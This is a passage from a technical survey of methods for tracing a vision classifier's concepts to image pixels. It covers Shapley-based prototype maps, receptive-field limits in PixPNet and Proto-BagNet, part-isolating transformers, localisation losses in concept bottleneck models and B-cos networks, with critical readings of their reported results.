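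For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the combined map scored 59.1 on the insertion test and 8.5 on the deletion test, compared with 58.0 and 9.5 for the best of eight other attribution methods. The LRP step seems to matter less than the multiplication. In a separate comparison, Grad-CAM, which weights feature maps by their gradients, scored 54.9 and 12.7 on its own. Replacing LRP with Grad-CAM inside ConEx gave 58.7 and 8.9, close to the full method's 59.2 and 8.3.

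These tests measure the combined map against the class probability, so they are weak evidence of whether the map for a single concept is right. A more direct test uses FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, and compares each part's score with the fall in the class logit when that part is removed. ConEx scored 0.64, and the best competitor scored 0.61. On this scale, 0.5 means zero correlation, so 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28 between a part's score and its effect.

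ConEx also doesn't trace concepts all the way to the pixels. It multiplies the two maps on the grid of the last convolutional layer, which has 7 × 7 positions for a ResNet-50 and a 224-pixel image. Enlarging the product to image size again assumes that the evidence at each grid position comes from the matching part of the image, even though one of the maps came from LRP. A pixel-level trace would require continuing the backward pass from that grid. Elisha and colleagues don't offer local maps for vision transformers.

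### Hiding the concept

Masking needs no access to the network's weights. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses SigLIP, a separate model that relates images to text, to find the 50 images that best match a concept's name. In each image, it selects the patches whose similarity to the concept is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean (about 7% of patches). It then hides them and records how much the classifier's output changes. Because a black patch can itself affect the classifier, the method tries seven kinds of filling, including blur and noise, and keeps the one that best removes the concept according to SigLIP.

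The method is fast, taking 238 seconds on an A100 graphics card for the two classification tasks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Only 6 of those seconds involved the classifier under study, and the rest of the work can be reused for other classifiers.

Tokas and colleagues compared the method's concept rankings with reference rankings on three networks. On CelebA, the rank correlations were 0.62, 0.51 and 0.42, while the best alternative for each network reached 0.32, 0.21 and 0.29. On COCO-Stuff, which uses COCO's images, the correlations were lower, between 0.26 and 0.34, but still higher than the alternatives'.

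The reference rankings also came from masking, which favours a masking method. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this objection and respond by training classifiers on images in which a coloured block revealed the class in 0% to 100% of cases. As the classifiers came to rely on the block, the average score of the real concepts fell, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. This supports the method's overall sensitivity but doesn't establish that it ranks individual concepts correctly, because the experiment averages over all of them.

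In Hide and Seek, SigLIP chooses the region for each concept, so the method doesn't trace the concept to the pixels the classifier used. If a bird classifier infers "red wing" from the head, SigLIP will still mark the wing. But hiding a region can check a map from another method. The user hides the wing and records the classifier's "red wing" activation instead of its species probability. If the activation hardly changes, the classifier probably relied on something else, as the bottleneck models that Raman and colleagues tested on CUB seem to have done. This check only works for concepts with a location, so it can't be used for the lighting of a scene.

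### Averaging over every possible removal

The effect of hiding a region depends on what else remains visible, as in the earlier example where the activation was the product of eye and beak evidence, both equal to 1. Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for this by averaging what each region adds to the activation over every possible order of revealing the regions. In the example, whichever region is revealed first adds 0 and the other then adds 1, so each receives one half.

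Shapley values also handle the two wings differently from PRP. Suppose the concept activation is the maximum similarity, one wing gives 4.4 and the other 4.3, and the activation is zero when both are hidden. The wing with the higher similarity adds 4.4 if it is revealed first and 0.1 if it is revealed second, for an average of 2.25. The other wing adds 4.3 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, for an average of 2.15. The shares add up to 4.4, and the map shows both wings.

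For a set of n pixels, the Shapley value of pixel i is:

ψᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S of pixels that exclude i, and f(S) is the network's output when a baseline value replaces every pixel outside S. The number of subsets of a 50,176-pixel image has about 15,000 digits, so any practical method has to approximate the sum.

Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, approximates Shapley values for ProtoPNet. They first removed the logarithm that turns distances into similarities, so that the class logits depend linearly on the distances. This changes the classifier, and they trained their own networks this way. To get maps for an existing ProtoPNet, one could keep its classifier and attribute the distance alone, but the maps would then no longer add up to an explanation of the class logit.

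For the approximation they used an existing algorithm called DASP. It groups the subsets by size. For each size d, it treats a random set of d visible pixels as an uncertain input with a mean and a variance, and calculates how both change from layer to layer. This gives the expected effect of adding pixel i to a random set of that size, and averaging over the sizes gives an estimate of ψᵢ. Every layer therefore needs a formula for the mean and variance of its output. Wolf and colleagues derived the missing ones for ProtoPNet. For the squared distance between a prototype p and a feature vector with means μ and variances σ², the expected value is:

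E[d²] = Σ ( (μₗ − pₗ)² + σₗ² )

The sum runs over the entries l of the vectors. The converted network reuses the trained weights and needs no further training, but computing a map took about 90 minutes on an A100, with 32 network evaluations per input feature.

The scores explain a distance, so evidence for the concept, which reduces that distance, has a negative sign. The scores should add up to the image's distance minus the baseline's distance. The training image behind a prototype has a distance of zero, so its scores should add up to the negative of the baseline's distance.

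### Testing the thousandfold gain

Wolf and colleagues compared ProtoPFaith with ProtoPNet's own maps, which violate several of the axioms that exact Shapley values satisfy. They tested eight combinations of five backbones and three datasets: CUB, Stanford Dogs and a set of chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. For each bird or dog network they drew 100 prototypes at random, and for the X-rays they used all 14.

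They summarised the rise in distance during their deletion test as the area over the perturbation curve. ProtoPFaith's area was more than 1,000 times ProtoPNet's in all eight cases. By their figures, seven of the ratios lie between about 1,050 and 12,800. The eighth, about 2.7 million, came from an X-ray network whose 14 prototypes had collapsed into three.

In that outlier, ProtoPNet's map scored 0.000012, and dividing by a number so close to zero produces an enormous factor. The distance starts at zero in this test, so a map that barely disturbs the network always leaves a tiny denominator. The scores are also hard to interpret. The published formula sums over classes, prototypes and removal steps but divides by roughly the sum of their counts instead of the product, so a score of 3.72 is not an average distance, although the divisor cancels in the ratio.

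In the deletion test of Xu-Darme and colleagues, the average similarity for ProtoTree fell about ten times as much with PRP as with upsampled maps. This test used a different attribution method and measure from the one that gave a factor of 1,000, so the two results don't contradict each other. Both show that the upsampled map is worse, but they differ on how much, so the factor of 1,000 is not a general measure of the difference.

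The way pixels are removed also matters. Wolf and colleagues set them to zero one at a time. ProtoPFaith can pick out isolated pixels, so removing them may leave specks scattered across the image. Specks that were absent from the training images can strongly affect a convolutional network's output, whether or not the removed pixels were important. Removing pixels in random order would show how much of the gain comes from scattering alone, but the published comparison includes only the two kinds of map. If the Shapley values were also computed with zero as the baseline, the test would favour them further, because they would measure the effect of the same kind of removal.

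ProtoPFaith may not satisfy all the axioms exactly, because they hold for exact Shapley values and it uses estimates from DASP. Those estimates depend on assumptions that don't hold in real networks. For example, DASP treats the values within a layer as independent, although many of them respond to the same pixels. Wolf and colleagues chose DASP because it had shown a smaller approximation error than competing methods, but a small error at each of 50,176 pixels can still add up to a large gap in the total. A user can easily check completeness by running the network on the image and on the baseline, then comparing the difference in distance with the sum of the pixel scores.

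These doubts don't rescue the upsampled map, but they leave open whether ProtoPFaith justifies its cost over PRP, which needs only a backward pass.

### When to leave the network unchanged

Attribution after training is the right choice when the goal is to study a particular network, such as a classifier that a hospital already uses and wants to audit. Retraining would produce a different network, whose maps might not apply to the one in use. Attribution after training also suits sparse autoencoders, which researchers usually train on the activations of an existing model. A backward pass from the strongest activation gives a reasonable first map. Masking the highlighted region and measuring the concept activation again checks that map without relying on the backward rules. If PRP and the masking test disagree, the map needs further work, and a model-randomisation test can show whether it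 depends on the trained weights at all.

No attribution method can correct what the network learned. For the networks that Furby and colleagues trained on fixed hands of cards, a more accurate map would only show the confusion between cards more clearly.

A better tracing method also cannot make scattered evidence compact. ProtoPFaith's maps often spread over the whole bird and much of the background, and Wolf and colleagues concede that they are harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's boxes. If a concept activation depends on most of the photograph, a small box around a wing leaves out part of the evidence. A user who needs a small region that contains all the evidence has to limit which pixels the network can use when it computes the concept.

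## Restricting the image region each concept can use

In a convolutional network, the kernel sizes and strides determine which pixels can affect each concept score, so a designer can choose the size of that region before training and calculate it by hand. A vision transformer has no such limit, so its designer has to divide the image into regions and process them separately.

### Calculating a receptive field

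Let r be the width of the receptive field and j the distance between neighbouring grid positions, both in pixels of the input image. Both start at 1. A layer with kernel width k and stride s changes them as follows:

new r = r + (k − 1) × j

new j = j × s

The kernel spans k neighbouring positions of the layer below. Those positions are j pixels apart, so the field grows by k − 1 steps of j pixels each. Three 3 × 3 convolutions with strides 2, 2 and 1 give these values:

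| Layer | Stride | Field width r | Spacing j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (none) | 1 | 1 |
| First convolution | 2 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 2 |
| Second convolution | 2 | 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 4 |
| Third convolution | 1 | 7 + 2 × 4 = 15 | 4 |

The score at each output position depends only on a square of 15 × 15 input pixels. Neighbouring squares start 4 pixels apart and overlap by 11 pixels, so one input pixel can affect up to 16 positions.

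Pooling layers follow the same rule. A 1 × 1 convolution doesn't widen the receptive field, so the two that ProtoPNet places after its backbone have no effect on it. A stride widens the field only through the layers that come after it, so its position affects the final width. Some versions of ResNet-50 apply the stride before the first 3 × 3 convolution of each later stage, which makes the final field 483 pixels wide. Others apply it in that convolution, which makes the field 427 pixels wide.

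### Mapping a prototype to its exact field

Carmichael and colleagues used receptive fields to build PixPNet, a prototype network that shows the image region each similarity depends on. Their algorithm goes through the network's operations in order and records exactly which input rows, columns and channels can affect each output. Unlike the simple recursion, it handles networks with branches and accounts for the image border. It would also work for a layer that swaps rows and columns.

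To locate a prototype, PixPNet finds the grid position with the highest similarity and draws a box around its receptive field. To make a heatmap, it starts with every pixel at zero, then raises each pixel to the highest similarity of any grid position whose receptive field includes it. This would give every pixel in the best position's field the same value, so PixPNet fades the values towards the edges of each field with a Gaussian curve, in line with research on effective receptive fields. The edge of the box is exact, but the shading inside it is based on an assumption about networks in general and doesn't measure which pixels mattered in the particular photograph.

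Carmichael and colleagues tested the maps by starting from random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels in each map's order. With a VGG13 backbone cut off after its fourth pooling layer, the prototype's similarity recovered once 13.0% of the pixels were restored using PixPNet's map, compared with 84.1% using the upsampled map. A full receptive field in that network covers 11.5% of the image, so restoring the right square is enough to explain most of PixPNet's advantage.

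On a ResNet-50 cut off after its third stage, full recovery from noise took 72.8% of the pixels with PixPNet's map, 97.8% with upsampling and 100% with PRP. This ranking conflicts with the deletion tests of Xu-Darme and colleagues, where PRP did much better than upsampling. The recovery test may favour a map that fills in a connected region over one that picks out scattered pixels, so the result is not strong evidence against PRP.

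### Finding a useful size

An exact box is of little use if it contains the whole image, but if the receptive field is too small, the network may not be able to tell similar birds apart. Carmichael and colleagues looked for a size between these extremes. They cut 21 pretrained networks off at various layers, added a new classifier to each and trained it for ten epochs on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. They then chose backbones that offered the best accuracy for their receptive field size and used them in PixPNet.

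The table shows results on uncropped CUB photographs. The widths follow from the recursion. On average, the fields cover a smaller share of the image than full squares would, because fields near the border extend beyond the photograph.

| Backbone | Field width (pixels) | Average share of image | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 76 | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG16, fourth pooling layer | 100 | 15.7% | 76.4% |
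| VGG19, fourth pooling layer | 124 | 22.8% | 77.1% |
| VGG13, fifth pooling layer | 156 | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 212 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 268 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, third stage | Whole image | 100% | 81.8% |

Reducing the field from the whole image to 76 pixels lowers accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 80.1% as the average share fell from 70.4% to 15.8%. For comparison, the best published result for ProtoPNet on CUB was 80.2%, but it used photographs cropped to the bird.

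PixPNet localises to object parts only with its smaller receptive fields, although Carmichael and colleagues describe it as the only network of its kind that truly does so. When it uses VGG19's fifth pooling layer, the central grid position can still depend on every pixel in the image. Even a receptive field 76 pixels square can include a small bird's head and much of its body.

A prototype counts as consistent if it falls on the same annotated bird part in at least 80% of the images. With the 76-pixel field, 66.9% of prototypes were consistent under PixPNet's mapping and 48.1% under upsampling. This measure always uses a window of 72 × 72 pixels, which suits a 76-pixel field but would make a prototype with a 268-pixel field seem much better localised than it is.

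### Small fields on retinal scans

A small receptive field should suit medical images in which the sign of disease is small. In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues tested this on drusen, fatty deposits under the retina that appear in cross-sectional scans of the eye. Their Proto-BagNet uses a BagNet backbone, which limits the field to 33 × 33 pixels of each 496 × 496 scan by replacing most of a ResNet's 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions. The network has five prototypes for diseased tissue and five for healthy tissue, and it averages each prototype's five highest similarities instead of using only the highest.

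On 498 test scans, Proto-BagNet was 96.8% accurate and a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone was 99.8%. These percentages correspond to about 16 errors for Proto-BagNet and one for the ProtoPNet, though Djoumessi and colleagues call the performance comparable. Fifteen of Proto-BagNet's 16 errors were scans with drusen that it classified as healthy.

The small receptive field seems to account for only part of this loss. A BagNet without prototypes was 98.8% accurate, making about six errors, while an ordinary ResNet-50 made about three. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that some of the constraints they added to the prototypes compete with accuracy.

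An ophthalmologist marked the drusen in 40 scans, and on average 84% of the regions that best matched Proto-BagNet's disease prototypes contained drusen. But when the researchers drew ProtoPNet's usual percentile box on Proto-BagNet's maps, it covered the entire retina, because several places had high similarity. A small receptive field therefore helps only if the display shows the receptive fields themselves.

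Djoumessi and colleagues also hid everything outside the best-matching regions and found that the classifier separated diseased from healthy scans as well as before. This result was almost guaranteed because the classifier uses only the scores from those regions. It could have changed only if hiding the rest had created better matches elsewhere. The check is therefore useful mainly for catching programming errors.

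The 33-pixel square worked because individual drusen fit inside it. A finding that doctors recognise from the overall shape of the retina would need a larger square.

### Why transformers need a different restriction

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a vector called a token. In an attention block, each token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on the image. After one block, every token can therefore depend on every pixel, however small the patches are. The network may learn to give distant patches little weight, but the architecture doesn't require it.

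One approach makes an attention map part of the prediction, so that only the tokens it selects contribute to the result. *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2025) argues that such maps can offer guarantees that a map computed after the prediction cannot. However, the guarantee extends to pixels only if the discarded patches could not have influenced the selected tokens earlier in the network. For example, if a token for a bird's wing has already absorbed information from the head, discarding the head's tokens does not remove that information.

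### Encoding each part alone

Existing part-based transformers lose much of their accuracy without information from outside the displayed parts. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) avoids this problem with IsoPartFormer, a transformer that processes each part of an object separately, so that every term of the decision depends only on the pixels credited with it.

IsoPartFormer first separates the bird from the background and divides it into six parts. It then runs the transformer on each part's tokens separately, removing all others from the input, so attention can use only that part. It also shifts the position information so that every part appears at the centre of the grid, which hides where the part was in the photograph. It averages the resulting tokens to describe the part.

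Some evidence depends on how two parts look together, such as a dark head above a pale chest. IsoPartFormer handles this with 15 pair terms, one for each pair of the six parts. For each pair, the two parts' tokens go through the first 36 of the transformer's 40 blocks separately and the last four together. The result appears in the explanation as the pair's contribution, and the terms for the individual parts stay unchanged.

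Each species c has a learned prototype for every part and every pair. The species' logit is a sum of how well they match:

logit = Σ s × wₖ × (cos(fₖ, Pₖ) − 1) + Σ (s′ / E) × (cos(fᵤᵥ, Qᵤᵥ) − 1)

The left-hand sum runs over the parts and the right-hand sum over the pairs. The vectors fₖ and fᵤᵥ describe part k and the pair u, v in the photograph, and Pₖ and Qᵤᵥ are the species' prototypes for them. The factor wₖ is the part's share of the bird's area, E is the number of pairs, and s and s′ are learned scales. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect match contributes zero and every other match lowers the logit.

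Because all the terms are zero or negative, the explanation compares each one with its average for the three next most likely species. If the head's term is −1 for the predicted species and averages −4 for the other three, the head contributes 3 to the predicted species' lead. The contributions of all parts and pairs add up exactly to that lead.

This result is coarser than a pixel map because IsoPartFormer shows how much the head contributed but not which of its pixels were responsible.

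### What isolation costs

With its largest backbone, IsoPartFormer reached 91.9% accuracy on CUB, compared with 92.6% for the same model with full attention. The gap was larger on two other datasets, at 3.1 points on a dataset of aircraft and 1.7 points on Stanford Cars. With a smaller backbone, IsoPartFormer reached 90.7% on CUB, compared with 92.2% with full attention.

These figures are far above PixPNet's, but they don't show that isolating parts works better than limiting a convolutional network's receptive field. The backbone, a large transformer pretrained without labels, already scored 89.9% with full attention and no fine-tuning.

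Tomczyk and colleagues added the components one at a time to measure the effect of each. The table includes their measure of cross-part conflation, the share of a part's evidence that changes when the other parts are removed from the image. The last column gives the rank correlation between the contribution the explanation assigns to a part and the effect of removing that part.

| Version | CUB accuracy | Cross-part conflation | Rank correlation |
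|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone with full attention | 89.9% | 8.2% | 0.53 |
| Parts isolated | 89.2% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Parts refined through smaller sub-parts | 89.2% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Pair terms added | 90.0% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Last blocks fine-tuned in isolation | 91.9% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Last blocks fine-tuned with full attention | 92.6% | 20.4% | 0.31 |

Isolation alone produced most of the gain in the correlation but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The pair terms recovered that loss and helped most on the quarter of photographs where the individual parts were most ambiguous, raising accuracy there by 2.9 points. Refining the parts made the sub-parts agree better with the annotated anatomy but did not affect accuracy.

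Fine-tuning with full attention gave the highest accuracy but the least reliable explanations. The parts' contributions still added up to the logit, but their correlation with the effects of removal was only 0.31, because each part's tokens also carried evidence from the rest of the bird. An exact sum over parts therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable explanation if the tokens for each part already contain information from other parts.

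The preprint reports a correlation of 0.90 for the finished model in the ablation and 0.94 in a comparison with other methods on 200 test photographs, where the best competitor reached 0.34. The main text doesn't explain the difference between 0.90 and 0.94, which might come from another sample of photographs or another training run. The 0.90 figure is the one to compare with the other rows of the ablation.

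Even complete isolation wouldn't guarantee a correlation of 1. Tomczyk and colleagues remove a part by painting it over, and the painted area still receives a score. Removing a part also changes the five pair terms that include it. The correlation was 0.85 both with and without the pair terms, so the painted area probably matters more.

### Where the part boundaries come from

IsoPartFormer isolates the parts only after it has assigned patches to them. It assigns the patches using features from a pretrained transformer with ordinary attention, so the boundary of the head can depend on the wing or any other part of the photograph. The mask that separates the bird from the background also comes from comparing features of whole images. The method therefore guarantees that each part's description depends only on the pixels inside its boundary once the boundaries are fixed.

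Information about the rest of the bird could still enter a part's score through the part's outline. The outline determines which patches are present in the transformer's input, and the training objective for the boundaries rewards divisions that help distinguish classes. In principle, the system could learn to draw the head slightly differently for different species.

The factor wₖ is a more direct exception because it is the part's area divided by the area of the whole bird. A larger tail therefore reduces the weight of the head even if the head's pixels and boundary stay the same. This makes the head's term depend on something outside the head, but only through one number that the explanation could easily display.

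Tests by Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that the outline contributes little evidence. When they replaced a part's pixels with a uniform colour, an average of 5.9% of its evidence remained. The painted region still had an outline, so this figure roughly indicates how much the outline could contribute by itself. It isn't a strict limit, because an outline might contribute more when combined with real feathers than with a flat colour.

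In another test, they replaced a part with the same part from a bird of a different species. On the fine-grained datasets, such as birds and cars, the term for the replaced part indicated the original class in at most 0.5% of cases and the new part's class in 57% to 80%. The terms for the other parts changed by at most 0.044, which is small, but they would not have changed at all if the terms were completely independent. The area weights are one possible cause of the change.

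A direct test would keep a part's pixels the same while changing the rest of the photograph, then have the system redraw the boundaries. The reported conflation of 0% presumably applies to fixed boundaries, since painting over most of a bird would otherwise change the features used to find its parts. Someone who needs a strict guarantee could use a fixed grid of squares, but the parts would no longer correspond to heads or wings.

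### A small test with people

Tomczyk and colleagues asked 33 people to pick the correct species from four candidates, using explanations from four systems. They succeeded in 43.4% of cases with IsoPartFormer, 40.4% with Grad-CAM, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer. Guessing would give 25%. ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer are part-based transformers without isolation.

The participants also tried to predict which species the model would choose. They were right in 51.5% of cases with IsoPartFormer and 46.5% with ProtoViT, the next best. They were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and this difference was largest with IsoPartFormer.

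The percentages fit 99 answers per system, so the lead over Grad-CAM in picking the correct species would be just three answers. Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only with PDiscoFormer. They call the study a pilot, and it is too small to show that isolating the parts makes explanations more useful to people. The systems also differed in accuracy and in how they displayed explanations.

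### Encouraging named concepts to stay in place

Two recent CBMs use training losses to encourage each concept to respond in the right part of the image, without changing the receptive field. This approach is easier to combine with an existing backbone, but it doesn't guarantee which pixels influence each concept.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, work without human concept labels. A language model proposes concepts such as "black beak", and CLIP, a model that relates images to text, estimates which concepts fit each patch of the image. The network also learns one prototype per concept. Its training loss has three terms:

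loss = class loss + α × location loss + β × auxiliary loss

The class loss rewards correct species predictions. The auxiliary loss trains the prototypes by using the ones that resemble each patch to classify the image, after CLIP has narrowed down the candidates. The location loss compares two maps for each concept. One shows how much each grid position contributes to the concept's score, and the other shows how closely each position resembles the concept's prototype. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two maps, a measure of how much two distributions differ, so training brings the contributions closer to the positions that match the prototype.

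On CUB, the model predicted 75.2% of species correctly. Two other CBMs without human labels, LfCBM and VLG-CBM, reached 73.2% and 76.5%. Jeon and colleagues then made a Grad-CAM map for each concept and checked whether its highlighted area included the point that humans had annotated for the relevant body part. It did for 72.4% of the concepts, compared with 65.3% for LfCBM and 53.8% for VLG-CBM. On Stanford Cars, the figure was 71.6%, compared with 38.3% for LfCBM.

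Part of this gain comes from larger highlighted areas. On CUB, the maps covered 51.2% of the annotated box on average, compared with 37.6% for LfCBM. But the overlap as a share of the combined area of the highlight and the box rose only from 28.3% to 29.7%, which means the highlight also covered more of the area outside the box.

The test also closely resembles the training objective. In this network, a concept's score is a linear function of the average feature vector, and the location loss uses the same contributions that Grad-CAM displays. A network trained to produce a certain map will therefore tend to improve when tested on that map. The improvement doesn't show that the pixels influencing each grid position have changed, because the loss doesn't limit which pixels the backbone can combine there.

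*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds the concept map into the network. A 1 × 1 convolution turns the feature vector at each grid position into one value per concept, forming a coarse map for each concept. An attention module then combines these maps with a summary of the whole image to produce the concept scores. The training loss penalises wrong classes and wrong concepts, and an entropy term pushes each grid position's values to concentrate on a few concepts. A contrastive term can make the concept scores of similar images more alike, but the default model omits it.

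Zhang and colleagues use a transformer backbone whose receptive field covers the entire image, and the 1 × 1 convolution doesn't narrow it. The concept scores also use information from the whole image through the summary, so a concept's map doesn't account for all of its score.

Zhang and colleagues tested SL-CBM on RIVAL-10, a dataset of everyday objects with outlined attributes such as horns and tails. SL-CBM predicted 90.2% of the concepts correctly, compared with 85.7% for CSS, an earlier CBM. Its concept maps were also more precise. By the paper's measure, 44.6% of the highlighted area fell inside the outlines, against 39.3% for CSS. But on a measure that also counted the parts of the outlines the maps missed, SL-CBM scored slightly lower than CSS, at 16.2% against 17.1%.

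When Zhang and colleagues set the weight of the entropy term too high, the maps became very sparse and the network learned less well. The loss itself can therefore make a map small, so a map's size does not measure how much of the image the concept depends on.

### Whether the concept uses less of the image

Zhang and colleagues also tested their maps without annotations, by keeping the highlighted area, masking the rest and recording how far the class probability fell. Maps that leave most of the image visible do better on this test. On RIVAL-10, an older model called PCBM had the smallest drop, about 0.6%, although its concept maps overlapped least with the outlines. SL-CBM's drop was 3.7%. Both figures measure changes in the class probability, so they don't identify which pixels the concept score needs. Finding those pixels requires changing the image and measuring the concept score itself.

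In a more relevant test, Jeon and colleagues blacked out the annotated box around each concept and measured how much of the concept's score remained, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1. On CUB, 79.3% of the score remained for their model, compared with 87.2% for LfCBM and 90.4% for VLG-CBM. The ordering was the same on a set of ImageNet animals, where 88.4% remained for their model. On photographs of skin diseases, 65.8% remained.

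The training seems to make concepts depend more on the correct region. Comparing these remainders with the average drops suggests that the typical score on CUB fell from about 0.85 to about 0.68. A score above 0.5 counts as present, so on average the model still classified "black beak" as present after the beak was gone.

Converting scores to a 0-to-1 scale compresses differences between high scores, so a remainder of 79% doesn't mean that 79% of the evidence came from outside the box. The black rectangle itself may also account for part of the drop. But the remaining score can't be due to the image content inside the box, which the rectangle covered. The better-looking map came with somewhat greater dependence on the right region, but enough evidence remained elsewhere to keep the average concept score above 0.5.

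## How B-cos transforms turn an output into a sum of pixel contributions

A limited receptive field shows which pixels could have contributed to a concept activation, but not how much each one did. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced the B-cos transform to replace the linear layers of image classifiers. Any output of the resulting network is exactly a sum of pixel contributions, so the amount from each pixel is known.

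### A single unit

An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and usually adds a constant, called the bias. A B-cos unit has no bias and scales its weight vector to length 1, written ŵ. It then multiplies the weighted sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input x and the weights:

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

The designer chooses the exponent B, usually 2. The cosine is 1 when the input and weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With B = 1, the cosine factor disappears and the unit is linear.

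Take ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and the input (3, 4). They point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for every B. The first input contributes 1.8 and the second 3.2. The input (5, 0) has the same length, but its cosine with the weights is only 0.6:

| B | Cosine factor for (5, 0) | Output for (5, 0) | Output for (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5 |
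| 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 5 |

The output of a B-cos unit cannot exceed the length of its input vector, and it reaches that limit only when the weight vector is aligned with the input. For a given input, training can also raise an ordinary unit's output by lengthening its weight vector, but it can raise a B-cos unit's output only by turning the weight vector towards the input.

We can treat the cosine factor as part of the weights. For the input (5, 0) and B = 2, the effective weights are 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), and 0.36 × 5 + 0.48 × 0 gives the output of 1.8. A B-cos unit is therefore dynamic-linear, which means it acts as a linear unit whose weights depend on the input.

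### From one unit to a network

A layer of B-cos units acts as a matrix of effective weights, and a stack of layers acts as the product of their matrices. The whole network therefore has the form:

f(x) = W(x)x

A network with two layers and B = 2 shows how this works. The first layer receives (3, 4) and has two units, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The first unit outputs 5. The other has a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs 1.8 and its effective weights are (0.6, 0). A unit in the second layer, with weights (0.8, 0.6), receives (5, 1.8). Its cosine is about 0.956, which gives effective weights of about (0.765, 0.574) and an output of 4.86. Multiplying the two layers gives the weights on the original input:

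0.765 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.574 × (0.6, 0) ≈ (0.803, 0.612)

The inputs 3 and 4 therefore contribute 2.41 and 2.45, which add up to 4.86. In a photograph, each pixel has several colour values, and the pixel's contribution is the sum of their contributions.

The same calculation works for a unit in any layer, so it can trace a concept activation as well as a class logit. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass, with the cosine factors fixed during the backward pass. Unlike in layer-wise relevance propagation, the user doesn't have to choose any rules, because the transform's formula determines how the output is divided among the pixels.

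The effective weights give only one of several exact ways to divide an output among its inputs. For the input (4, 3), the unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2 outputs 4.608, and its effective weights assign 2.304 to each input. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input gives 1.66 and 2.95, which have the same total. The split differs because the gradient also includes how the cosine would change. The effective weights describe how the network weighted this input, so they don't predict how the output would change if part of the input were removed.

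### Why a bias breaks the sum

Suppose the first unit had a bias of 2. For the input (3, 4) it would output 7. The inputs would still contribute 1.8 and 3.2, and the remaining 2 would come from the bias, not from any pixel. In a deep network, biases in early layers also pass through the later layers, so the output becomes W(x)x + b(x), where b(x) is the total contribution of the biases.

This remainder can determine the prediction. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) measured it in small networks that had biases and were trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. With two common types of normalisation layer, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest class logits. A pixel map for such a network could omit the main reason why the top class scored highest.

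### What is missing from a ReLU network

Removing the biases from an ordinary ReLU network also makes its pixel contributions add up to the output. ReLU either passes a value on unchanged or sets it to zero, so for a given image the output is again a matrix times the input. This matrix is the gradient, and people can rarely make sense of it.

A linear unit can use its weights to cancel irrelevant input. Suppose one pixel contains a signal of 2 on top of a background of 5, and another contains only the background. Weights of 1 and −1 isolate the signal, because the contributions of 7 and −5 add up to 2. But the second pixel gets a score of −5 although it contains no signal, and 5 of the first pixel's 7 comes from the background.

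A B-cos unit discourages this solution. With weights scaled to length 1, a linear unit would output 1.41. The cosine between the weights and the input (7, 5) is only 0.16, so a B-cos unit with B = 2 outputs 0.23. Because weights that work by cancellation produce weak outputs, the network has to learn weights that resemble the signal.

### How training aligns the weights

B-cos networks train with the binary cross-entropy loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A low loss requires a large logit for the correct class, and because every unit's output is bounded, the network can produce one only if its weights align well with their inputs. The loss also penalises large logits for wrong classes, so the weights should align with patterns that distinguish a class, such as a woodpecker's red head, rather than patterns that classes share, such as the bark behind both woodpeckers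 and nuthatches.

Böhle and colleagues illustrate the effect with two tasks in which a single unit must separate a cluster of red points from other points. The red cluster is the same in both tasks, but the other points differ. With B = 1, the best weights differ greatly between the tasks because they mark a boundary between the groups. With a large B, the best weights point at the red cluster in both tasks, so a person looking at them would see what a red point looks like.

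This argument gives a reason to expect readable weights in deep networks but doesn't prove that training produces them. The usual test is the grid pointing game. The tester combines nine images of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid, computes each pixel's contribution to the logit of one class, and measures the share of positive contributions that falls on that class's image. Contributions spread evenly over the grid would score 11%.

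*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao et al., 2024) used this test while fine-tuning an ordinary ResNet-18 with different values of B. The grid score rose from 33.8% at B = 1 to 68.1% at 1.25, 84.2% at 1.5 and 87.4% at 2. For a ResNet-50, it rose from 45.8% at B = 1 to 92.4% at B = 2. Accuracy hardly changed, so most of the gain in the maps came from alignment, not from a better classifier.

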